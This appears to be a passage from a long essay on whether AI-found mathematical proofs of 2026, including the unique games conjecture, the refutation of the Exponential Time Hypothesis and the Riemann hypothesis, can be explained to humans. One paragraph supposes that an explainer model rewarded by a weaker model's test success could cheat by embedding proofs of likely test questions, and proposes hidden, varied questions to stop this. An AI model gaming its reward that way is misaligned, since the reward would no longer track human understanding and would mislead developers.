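For explanation, the bigger limitation is that the judges scored only the final proofs, so nobody tested whether a list of techniques helps a reader. Such a list is closer to a plan than to an insight as defined here, because "construct n! + 1" identifies the main step without giving its purpose. The labels include some motivation, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote it after seeing the proof, under instructions to sound like an expert meeting the problem for the first time. In one label, the conditions of a problem "naturally suggest" the first step. A model trained on such text might learn to give reasons for its choices, or it might learn only to describe them as natural.

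### A limit of the models or of the rewards?

For restatements and plans, the gap seems to result mostly from what models are rewarded for. Kirchner and colleagues got readable or unreadable solutions from the same starting model by changing what they rewarded, and Kim and Lee's translator lost almost no accuracy. Petrov and colleagues found that conciseness, freedom from heavy calculation and ease of following were only weakly related to accuracy across models, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, which suggests that training for correctness alone doesn't improve these qualities much.

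However, some qualities are harder to change than others. When Petrov and colleagues strongly asked models to be brief, the median change in rating implies that a model's new solutions would be rated more concise than its old ones about 94% of the time. When they asked for arguments that were easier to follow, the figure was only 54%. Models may already write about as simply as these problems allow, or they may be able to shorten a proof but not make it clearer. A request is much weaker than training, so these results don't establish a limit on what training could do.

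Whether a model can be trained to convey insight is still an open question, because none of these experiments rewarded a model for helping a reader use a method elsewhere. Lean could help provide such a reward. For example, a weaker model could read an explanation of Euclid's theorem and then try to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Lean would check the weaker model's proofs, and the explainer's reward would be the increase in that model's success rate.

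The explainer could cheat by putting proofs of likely test questions in its explanation, so the questions would have to be varied and hidden from it. Someone would also have to find suitable questions, which is easy for Euclid's theorem but hard for a theorem whose method nobody yet understands. And the weaker model might learn from explanations that leave people confused, so developers would still need some human readers to check that the reward tracked human understanding.

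## What happened when experts read the unique games proof and other AI results?

The AI proofs of 2026 are a harder test than those experiments, which used no new mathematics. They settled questions that had been open for years, so a model had no textbook explanation to repeat. Specialists began reading them at once, sometimes with a model's help. OpenAI released one of the most prominent, a proof of the unique games conjecture, on 6 October 2026.

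### The unique games conjecture

In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. Each constraint links two variables, and for any value of one, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. For example, let x, y and z each be 0, 1 or 2, and let counting wrap around, so that 2 + 1 = 0. Any two of the constraints y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 2 can hold together, but all three can't, because they give x = x + 4, which is the same as x = x + 1.

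You can easily check whether all the constraints in a game can be satisfied at once. Once you pick a value for one variable, the constraints determine the value of every variable connected to it. If this leads to a contradiction, you try the next value. But the method fails if even a few constraints are bad, because one bad constraint can make all the later values wrong.

In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that no other fast method works either. In some games an assignment satisfies at least 99% of the constraints, and in others no assignment satisfies more than 1%. Khot conjectured that telling these two kinds of game apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, if the variables can take enough values. The conjecture also covers percentages closer to 100 and 0, however close they are.

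The conjecture matters mostly because, as Aaronson explains, it implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming. One of these is Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Semidefinite programming always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

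People had already proved part of the unique games conjecture. Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) describes a theorem with the same form as the conjecture, but with about 50% in place of 99%. In September 2026, when rumours spread that OpenAI had a full proof, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). So well-prepared readers were already waiting for the proof.

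### The October release

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's initial release, grouped into 372 families of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and listed 63% of the 372 families as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

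The unique games proof is among those with a Lean version. The Lean version has 475 files and covers the full conjecture. It also proves from scratch several large theorems that the argument relies on.

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If the unique games proof was typical, one agent had worked through the whole argument and could in principle have explained it, whereas a team of agents might have assembled a proof that none of them had seen as a whole.

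### Moshkovitz's first reading

Dana Moshkovitz had been working toward a proof of the conjecture for as long as Aaronson, her husband, had known her. On the evening of the release, she sent him her first impressions. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help", and she found many of the citations irrelevant or confusing. The paper also used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out that use.

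The proof centres on a code that represents each value in a game by a long table of entries. Specialists know several such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code", but Moshkovitz recognized neither in the proof. She described its code as a bizarre recursive construction and "some alien craziness", though she still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

The statements that OpenAI's model Astra pieced together for her were the completeness and soundness of this code's noise test. Completeness means that a table correctly encoding a value nearly always passes the test. Soundness means, roughly, that any table passing often enough must be related to a correct one. A human author would normally put these statements near the beginning, so that readers know what the rest of the construction has to achieve. In Hamami and Morris's terms, they belong to the upper branches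 of the plan.

So a model could recover an important part of the plan in one evening from a paper that an expert could hardly read. However, Moshkovitz called the statements reasonable, which doesn't mean she had checked them. She also knew what to ask for, while a reader who had never seen a proof of this kind wouldn't know that it needed a completeness claim. Nothing in her messages suggests that she had learned why the code takes the form it does, which would be closer to an insight.

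### What the strange code is for

Xie's fuller account of the code makes the construction look less arbitrary. The main part is a decoder, a rule C that turns a long string of bits x into a short answer. Adding a short string k to x also changes the answer by k. This property lets the final constraints be unique, like y = x + 1 in the small example.

The test adds a random string a to x as noise and checks whether the answer stays the same. The noise must meet two requirements that are hard to satisfy together. It must rarely change C(x), so that honest tables pass. It must also change the output of any linear rule with enough independent output bits at least one time in eight, so that cheating strategies made from such rules fail.

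This explains at least one odd feature of the decoder, which is that C has to be nonlinear. If C were linear, it would be one of the rules whose output the noise changes at least one time in eight, and honest tables would fail too often. The proof builds C from products of pairs of coordinates, (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂), and repeatedly nests the construction inside itself, which is presumably the recursion that struck Moshkovitz. The noise defeats the more complicated cheating strategies, so an existing theorem from the work on the 50% version can deal with the rest.

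Xie also compares the proof with an earlier attempt. In 2018 Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed tests based on polynomials of higher degree, but couldn't make them work with the rest of the argument. The AI proof keeps the degree at two and changes the noise instead. Xie's sentence about this change may be the most useful one in the entry for a specialist, because it identifies the decision that let the proof succeed where the earlier attempt hadn't.

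The entry also bears on Moshkovitz's complaint about impossibility results. Sanjeev Arora, Barak and Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that is slow, but faster than exhaustive search. If the new proof turned every hard logic problem into a unique game only slightly larger, that algorithm would solve the logic problems surprisingly fast too. Xie notes that the games in the proof are much too large for this to happen, and that the paper never discusses the point.

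AI produced much of this explanation. A model read each of the 38 families in the survey, picked out up to three new devices in each, traced them through the proof and compared them with earlier work. A later review corrected statements and checked selected arguments, but didn't verify the proofs. The first stage describes the release as of 11 October, five days after it came out, so it took less than a week to get a plan of the proof, with reasons for some of the main choices. The plan may not be accurate in every detail, and it is far too dense for anyone outside the field.

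Xie tried to use one of the extracted ideas elsewhere, which is the hardest of the three levels to reach. Another manuscript in the release proves that certain circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates must be very large. Xie combined a lemma from that manuscript with known techniques to get a lower bound on the size of circuits with any fixed number of layers. The full proof is to appear in a separate paper. If it holds up, a short description of a machine's lemma was enough to lead to a further theorem, although the lemma did not come from the unique games proof.

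### The model's own notes

OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results. These could help with explanation if they include reasons that the finished papers leave out, as the unique games summary does. According to Xie, the model arrived at the conjecture as a subgoal while working on a different prompt about how well semidefinite programming can do. At another point, the proof needs many good pieces of a certain kind, but an earlier theorem guarantees only one. The summary reads "KMS just existence of one fiber, need union randomization argument", where KMS refers to the theorem's authors.

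This is some evidence that the model had a plan, since it records what was missing and what might fill the gap. It is also nearly useless to anyone who doesn't already know the theorem. The notes only summarize the search, so they could make it look more orderly than it was.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, another expert, Yuen, describes a similar experience with an earlier OpenAI proof, from August 2026. The proof shows that when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Yuen had proved a polynomial rate in 2016 and had hoped to return to the problem to prove an exponential one. Yuen could see almost immediately that the new proof started from the 2016 paper and got past its limitations with techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew. But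 Yuen expected to need time to digest the proof, and found OpenAI's reasoning document "interesting but opaque".

### Fortnow asks Claude for a better version

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked Claude to write a better version of the unique games paper, and by 18 October he had posted the result as an expository paper. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he writes that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but is better at writing them up.

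This fits the weakest of the conclusions about proving and explaining, that some model can explain a proof, whether or not that model found the proof. But the evidence so far is one experienced reader's opinion of the writing. Fortnow doesn't say that he learned the proof from Claude's version, and no specialist in unique games seems to have published an assessment of it. The Lean proof doesn't guarantee anything about Claude's paper either. Someone would have to compare the Lean proof, OpenAI's paper and Claude's paper to know whether all three contain the same argument.

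Bill Gasarch asked on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow, why OpenAI didn't ask Claude for better write-ups. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI committed to improving the exposition in future releases, which is close to an admission that it needed improving.

A company has reason not to publish its results in a competitor's words, but OpenAI probably didn't need Claude, since Moshkovitz got clear statements from an OpenAI model. The computing required doesn't seem to be the reason either. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a rewrite would probably have taken less. Lack of time is a slightly better explanation. The unique games manuscript is dated 23 September, 13 days before the release, but many others were finished in the same two weeks. Checking hundreds of rewritten papers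 would also have been a lot of work, since rewriting for clarity can introduce errors.

The most likely reason is that OpenAI prioritized producing proofs over making them readable. If so, the original paper shows how the model writes by default, but is little evidence of how well it could have explained the proof on request.

### Human first drafts

People who complain about OpenAI's papers can also give human authors too much credit. In 1985, when Fortnow was a new graduate student, his adviser Michael Sipser gave him a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad that proved the switching lemma, an important result about circuits. Fortnow spent many hours on it until he felt that he had checked every step. When he began to present it, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, but Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that he "had nothing" to offer.

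He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs, even after hearing their authors explain them. So if an expert can't find the idea in a new AI proof within a few days, that is only weak evidence that the idea is missing.

The 50% version of unique games followed a similar course. A Windows on Theory post explains it using a reduction that its author calls "morally related" to the original but not identical. The author preferred this reduction because it was much easier to understand, but warned that it might contain a mistake because there was no full written proof. Khot's own overview, *On the Proof of the 2-to-2 Games Conjecture* (2019), appeared about 20 months after that post. Experts, too, are willing to give up some faithfulness for clarity, and they can take a long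 time to produce an explanation.

Gasarch likewise predicted that people would eventually produce enlightening accounts of the October proofs. For one later result, people produced such an account in about two days.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables, trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than 0. Under this hypothesis, better algorithms could reduce the number of steps, but it would still grow exponentially with n.

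On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes this, with a Lean proof, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's bound as a constant times n · (log log n)/√(log n). The factor after n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, but it shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the constant and using logarithms to base 2, the factor is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

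By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that was simpler because it did not aim for the best possible bound. Any exponent that grows more slowly than n is enough to refute the hypothesis, which means much of the work behind a sharp bound distracts a reader who wants to see why the method works. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's paper rather than OpenAI's.

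OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof. Others didn't wait for them, and a month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that there was now an even simpler refutation.

The argument evidently had a core that experts could find and restate quickly. Fortnow's post doesn't mention whether O'Donnell or Kintali used AI, so it is unclear how much credit models deserve. People wrote the accounts he recommends, so these accounts are better evidence that machine proofs can be explained to humans than that machines can explain them.

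### Finding the limits of the new algorithms

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider also calculated when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search, which OpenAI's paper left out. The version with the best bound stops at 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the algorithm tries everything on every problem that anyone could actually pose. Szeider also found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. A reader who used that paper to explain the Lean proof would therefore get the bound wrong, although either bound refutes the hypothesis.

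Before the end of October, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) had examined whether a cleverer algorithm of the same kind could become useful at a realistic input size. It defines a class of algorithms that includes the published recursion and the paper's own improvements, and proves a limit on their speed. On one family of inputs, any algorithm in the class needs at least about 2^(S/log₂ K) steps, where S measures the size of the input and K is the number of nodes in it. For the exponent to fall to S/100, an input would need at least 2¹⁰⁰ nodes.

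This is much more than a plan. Someone who can define a class of similar methods and prove the limits they all share has learned something general from the original, much as understanding Euclid's proof includes seeing why the same argument doesn't show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. By that test, readers gained an insight from the refutation within days.

Some follow-up work needed much less understanding. Hundreds of results in computer science assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rescue many of them by replacing that assumption with a weaker one, which rules out only algorithms whose exponent is at most n to some fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are too slow to refute the weaker hypothesis. This work is valuable, but even a completely unexplained proof would have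 been enough to prompt it, because it depends on the old hypothesis being false and on how fast the new algorithms run, not on how they work.

### Three proofs of the Komlós conjecture

The Komlós conjecture is an example of a result whose first machine proof was hard to read. According to the conjecture, given any list of vectors of length at most 1, you can put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that every coordinate of the sum stays below a fixed constant in absolute value. The same constant must work for any number of vectors and dimensions. For example, with two plus signs, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) add up to (1.4, 0.2), so neither coordinate exceeds 1.4.

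*Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what happened after a system called the Odin Automatic AI Research Agent produced a proof. The proof was technical and used a lot of heavy machinery. It gave a constant of about 7.5, which a second AI-assisted proof, by Akbas and Sra, reduced to about 6.9. Most of the machinery turned out to be needed only for the constant. The mathematician Afonso Bandeira found a simplified version, and as with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the argument was clearer when the goal was a weaker result.

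Karingula and Lovett went further and found an elementary proof, which *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* explains in detail. A third proof takes the form of an algorithm. Nikhil Bansal wrote a simplified account of it that emphasizes how the proof differs from earlier attempts, which is what a specialist who had tried and failed would most want to know.

By November 2026, readers could choose between several explanations. But only Bandeira's explains the first AI proof, and it leaves out most of the technical machinery. Someone who learns the elementary proof will understand why the conjecture is true, but won't have learned how Odin's argument works.

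## Has anyone been able to explain the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released on 20 November 2026 without a paper, so anyone who wanted an explanation had to extract it from Lean code. OpenAI's October proofs had come with papers, though they were badly written.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When s = 2, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a website that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at Dunn's request, shows that ζ(s) is also a product with one factor for each prime, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Facts about ζ are therefore often facts about primes.

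Mathematicians extend ζ to complex numbers a + bi, including many for which the sum has no total. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part a = ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. The generalized hypothesis is the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

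Dunn's website is clear, but only one of its eight chapters is about the new proof, and people have been explaining the conjecture itself since the nineteenth century.

### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude from early October to mid-November. He then posted a four-page note and the archive of 175,187 Lean files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments, and in it Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

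There was also a prose version, drafted with Claude, which Alpöge chose not to publish. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then said three days later that this had been a joke. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would still take more than three years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge says that Theorem 1 of the long version began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½, and prose like this is the least useful kind of restatement.

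Checking the proof was much quicker than explaining it. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

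A person still has to read the statement, which is short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. One clause excludes s = 1, where ζ has no value in ordinary mathematics. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and Mathlib's ζ(1) happens to be about −0.98. An early draft lacked this clause, and it would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes if that value had been 0.

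On 22 November, Maier reported that the proof had passed nearly every check, but that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end.

### The first guides

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo who was also checking the Lean code, had posted a guide by then. The first version, posted on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the next day's version had 265. Rubinstein wrote it with Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and he calls it a work in progress.

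The guide covers only the original hypothesis, for ζ, and Rubinstein aims for the style of classical number theory. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which is an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and from two further estimates, which he proves using published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language and states that the guide proves none of them outright.

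That is a large gap, because the main inequality is the hard part. But thirteen precise statements are much easier to ask about than 175,187 files. In Hamami and Morris's terms, the guide gives the top of the tree and labels thirteen branches still to be filled in. The second version also works through the simplest case of the construction in full, as a student would want.

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the proof into fourteen components in four layers: the arithmetic tools, the estimate they produce, the analysis that uses the estimate, and the final theorems. It links 107 declarations to their places in the code. It also reports that Lean checked the last part separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption, so a reader can be sure that the hypothesis follows if the estimate holds. This is a good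 example of linking an explanation to a checked proof, although it covers the easier half.

Another reader tried to match the steps in Alpöge's note to names in the code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map, shows these matches and grades each one from clear to weak. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* warns that the matching is one person's interpretation, based on searching and partial reading.

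### The route of the proof

In outline, the proof supposes that ζ has a zero with real part greater than ½. Such a zero would make the primes bunch together and thin out more than the hypothesis allows, and a single weighted sum over primes can detect this. The proof builds a large family of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, and passes them along a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Each lift brings in another copy of the prime sum. Estimating the size of the result in two ways limits all the copies together, so dividing by the number of lifts gives a limit on one copy. That limit is too small for the supposed zero to exist. A symmetry of ζ then rules out zeros with real part less than ½.

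The prime sum is easier to understand with numbers. For each power of a prime p up to y, take log p (the natural logarithm) and multiply it by y/n − 1, where n is the prime power. Adding these up for y = 10 means using n = 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the total is about 9.11. The expected value is

y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π,

where γ is about 0.577. For y = 10 this is about 9.09, so the difference is only 0.02. The atlas shows the band in which the Riemann hypothesis forces the difference to stay, about 0.046√y on either side. For y = 10, that allows 0.15.

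A zero with real part β adds a wave to the difference, and the wave's height grows like y^β. If β were 0.6, the wave would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √y. Because the wave swings up and down, limiting how far the sum rises above its expected value is enough. This is why the atlas calls the hard estimate "one-sided". For suitable versions of the prime sum, the estimate keeps the rise below x^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound doesn't have to hold for every x. In the original proof, it holds on ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as necessary.

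So within a day or two, a reader could understand what the estimate was for and why it would be enough. The early guides were much less helpful for understanding why the estimate is true.

### Unrolling and rolling up

To make the proof easier to read, volunteers started a project called rh-trim, which used automatic tools to delete code that the final theorems never used. Jay reports that this would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled.

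On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released the rewritten proof that he had produced with colleagues and Claude, in a readable edition and a compact one. The compact edition is 76,000 lines long, more than 99% shorter than the original. An ordinary computer can compile the new version in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful one.

Sernau said he couldn't disclose much about the method, but he described its main idea. He expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for places to simplify it, and then reorganized it into definitions and lemmas. This let him simplify across files.

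Simplifying the unrolled proof can remove much more than deleting unused code. Suppose one file turns a sum into an integral, and a much later file turns the integral back into the same sum. The final theorem depends on both steps, so a tool that removes only unused code has to keep them. In the unrolled proof, the two steps may be next to each other, and both can be removed. The original proof seems to have contained little unused code but many unnecessary steps.

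Rolling the proof up again also matters for explanation, because it involves choosing new definitions, which according to Letovsky can make a proof easier to understand as well as shorter.

Some of the savings came from changing the mathematics, because parts of the proof needed completely new arguments. Sernau gives the example of removing everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, an old question in number theory. Someone who understands the rewritten proof will have understood a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but parts of it differ from the proof that Alpöge and Claude found first.

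Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation in both editions, and the people involved mainly gave directions and suggestions. Other models may be able to do similar work. Jay quotes a comment from a developer who said that when Anthropic's version appeared, he or she had used a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 subscription to redo about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, though nobody seems to have checked that figure.

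The new version still had no accompanying paper, and no mathematician had read all of it. Jay estimated that a prose version of the compact edition would take fewer than 1,300 pages, but this estimate is based on the original filling 250,000 pages. If the original filled 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310.

### A written proof

The first complete prose account, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026), appeared in late November and runs to about 700 pages. It follows the readable edition's arrangement of the argument but relies only on published mathematics, without citing the Lean code. Codex and Claude helped Liu with the drafting, references, reasoning and checking.

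Liu's introduction also explains much better why the hard estimate is true. The argument goes back to Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. In its simplest form, the method bounds the number N of points in a set by finding a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but vanishes m times at each point. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated ones, so mN is at most D and N is at most D/m. A larger m gives a better bound, as long as D doesn't grow too quickly.

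Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing m times. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of m theta lifts. In Liu's version, the quantity to bound is R, which contains the prime sum. The proof selects n forms from a space of dimension D and considers a determinant, a number that measures the volume they span. Each lift lowers the upper bound on the logarithm of this volume by an amount proportional to R. But the volume also has a lower bound, for much the same reason that a whole number other than 0 can't be smaller than 1 in size. Comparing the two bounds gives

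D(A − 3L) ≤ n(A − mR + L) + 2DI,

where A is a normalization that appears on both sides, and L and I are error terms. The proof makes n almost equal to D. Treating them as equal and dividing by D leaves

A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I,

and so mR ≤ 4L + 2I. The large term A has cancelled, and the bound on R is the error divided by m. Liu takes m to be the smallest power of 2 that is at least √x. The errors are small enough that dividing them by about √x gives the square root in the bound on the primes.

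This explains the hard part in less than a page. It doesn't show why the error terms are so small, which is most of the work in the other 700 pages. But someone who knows Stepanov's method can now see why a mathematician would want a chain of lifts, so the choice no longer looks arbitrary, just as McKay's strings stop looking arbitrary after the multiplication table example.

In the introduction, Liu also takes the chain's length, √x lifts, as given and doesn't explain why the same argument wouldn't give a better bound with a longer chain. A better bound is impossible because ζ has zeros on the line, which make the prime sum fluctuate by about √x. So one of the estimates must fail for longer chains, or its errors must grow.

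Alpöge called this choice the most striking step in the discovery, and he credits it to Claude. This is some evidence that Claude had a plan when it found the proof, because the length of the chain is a high-level decision. The evidence would be stronger if Claude's reason for suggesting it were also public.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared on 2 December, is the shortest account, at under 700 pages, and builds on the work of both Sernau and Rubinstein. Holtz derives the hypothesis from an average of a prime sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. The sum uses only primes that remain prime in a certain larger number system, chosen so that any supposed zero of ζ still has a detectable effect on the sum. The paper also expresses the remaining arithmetic estimate in a simpler form, but Holtz states that it does not derive the bound this estimate needs,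 which is the same hard part that the first guides left out.

### Using the method elsewhere

By the end of November, mathematicians had used the method to prove something new. On 29 November, Liu and AxiomMath, an AI company, independently released proofs of the Riemann hypothesis for many Dedekind zeta functions, which are the counterparts of ζ in larger number systems. Both proofs use the same strategy of theta lifts and a determinant, but adapt it differently. Liu enlarges the number system to one where the method works, then descends to the original. AxiomMath first proves the result for one class of number systems, using a known result called the averaged Colmez formula, and then deduces the other class from it.

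The strategy was extended in two different ways within nine days, which suggests that it can be separated from the code in which it first appeared. By the test used for Euclid's theorem, this looks like insight. However, Alpöge had predicted an extension of this kind in his note, so the new application was not very distant. It is also unclear whose insight it was. If a model adapted the strategy under a person's supervision, the strategy may have been extended without anyone understanding why it works.

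That distinction is central to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), an essay by a forensic psychiatrist who writes about mathematics as an outsider. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that the theorem is true and understanding why it is true. He argues that an AI might write an excellent exposition, but the debt remains until people can use the ideas. This is close to the definition of insight used here, and it rightly judges an exposition by what readers can do with it. De Toffoli and Duede go further and say that an argument that gives people no understanding should not be called a proof.

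### What specialists have said

Number theorists have been cautious so far. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying soon after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Liu's introduction has since given at least part of a reason, but no specialist who didn't help write one of these accounts seems to have announced that they can follow the whole proof. People are evidently reading Liu's paper, since Liu thanks one reader for finding an error in it.

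Lean checked the readable edition, but not Liu's 700 pages of prose. The prose follows that edition closely enough that someone could link Liu's propositions to the edition's lemmas and look for mismatches like the ones in the Navier–Stokes paper. This would be far easier than comparing the prose with the original archive.

More explanations are on the way. Fukui reports that three mathematicians, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman, have proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. A mathematician named Zhang has written preliminary notes, and AI agents have produced a commentary on each unit of the compact edition, which no human has refereed. Alpöge also plans to give talks and write up the argument properly. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao's view that the most valuable stage comes later, when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than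 its first proof".

### How much did the models explain?

Models did a large share of the explaining. Claude wrote the documentation for the readable edition five days after the first release, and Rubinstein and Liu both used models from more than one company. This is the best evidence yet that some model can explain a finished proof given enough computation, which is the weakest conclusion about proving and explaining. The explanations include a plan of the proof and, if Liu's account holds up, a full restatement. Limited context windows evidently didn't prevent models from working out the structure of the original archive.

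There is less support for the stronger claim that a model able to find a proof must be able to explain it. Claude could prove the theorem and write prose about it, but its first attempt to do both produced a 60,000-page document. Alpöge wasn't trying very hard for readability, so this doesn't show what Claude could have done if he had asked for a short explanation. But to improve the document later, Sernau and Claude had to reorganize the proof and replace some of its arguments, which is closer to finding a new proof than to translating an old one. It therefore looks doubtful that explaining this proof is easier than finding it, even if explaining it only means restating it readably.

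People also chose what to ask for at every stage. Rubinstein wanted the style of classical number theory, Sernau wanted a shorter proof, and Liu wanted one that didn't depend on Lean. None of them has published a test in which a mathematician questions the model that found the proof and someone else marks the answers. A good first question would be why the chain has √x lifts and which estimate fails if there are more.

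## Could a correct proof have no explanation that humans find meaningful?

The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, but its plan turned out to fit on a page. Other theorems may have no proof with such a short plan. If the only proof of a theorem is a vast computation, even a perfect explainer could say little more than that the proof checks all the cases.

### Long proofs with short explanations

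In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that the length of a proof can depend enormously on the choice of axioms. Let S be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, T a stronger system, and f any computable function, however fast it grows. According to Gödel's speed-up theorem, some theorem is provable in both systems, but its shortest proof in S is longer than f(k), where k is the length of its shortest proof in T.

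For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can express the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols." (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove that it is false by checking the short proof symbol by symbol. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the sentence and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence has no short proof and is therefore true. It has a long proof, which lists every string shorter than a googolplex symbols and checks that none of them proves the sentence.

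Anyone who accepts the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent can use the previous paragraph as a proof. Without that axiom, the proof would not fit in the observable universe, but a few sentences explain why the theorem is true.

Harvey Friedman found more natural examples than Gödel's sentence, which may look like a trick. One concerns sequences of trees (branching diagrams with a root) in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 points. In any long enough sequence of this kind, some tree fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove this, but its shortest proof has at least A(1000) symbols, where A(0) = 1 and each A(n + 1) is 2 to the power A(n). A(5) already has 19,729 digits. There is a short proof that uses infinite sequences. If the claim were false, there would be such sequences of every finite length in which no tree fits inside a later one. One could build an infinite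 sequence with the same property from them, but Joseph Kruskal proved that none exists.

A stronger system doesn't solve the problem for every theorem. In any consistent system that includes arithmetic, no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to the limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can do this. Lean's logic is far stronger than Peano arithmetic, so Gödel's sentence has a short proof in Lean, but other short statements have only enormous ones.

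These results limit how short proofs can be, but they don't show which theorems people can explain. A reader can understand a list of a googolplex checks by understanding the rule that generates it. A short proof can also explain nothing, like the one-line Lean proof about sums of two squares. No result of this kind shows that a particular theorem someone cares about has only long proofs.

### The four color theorem

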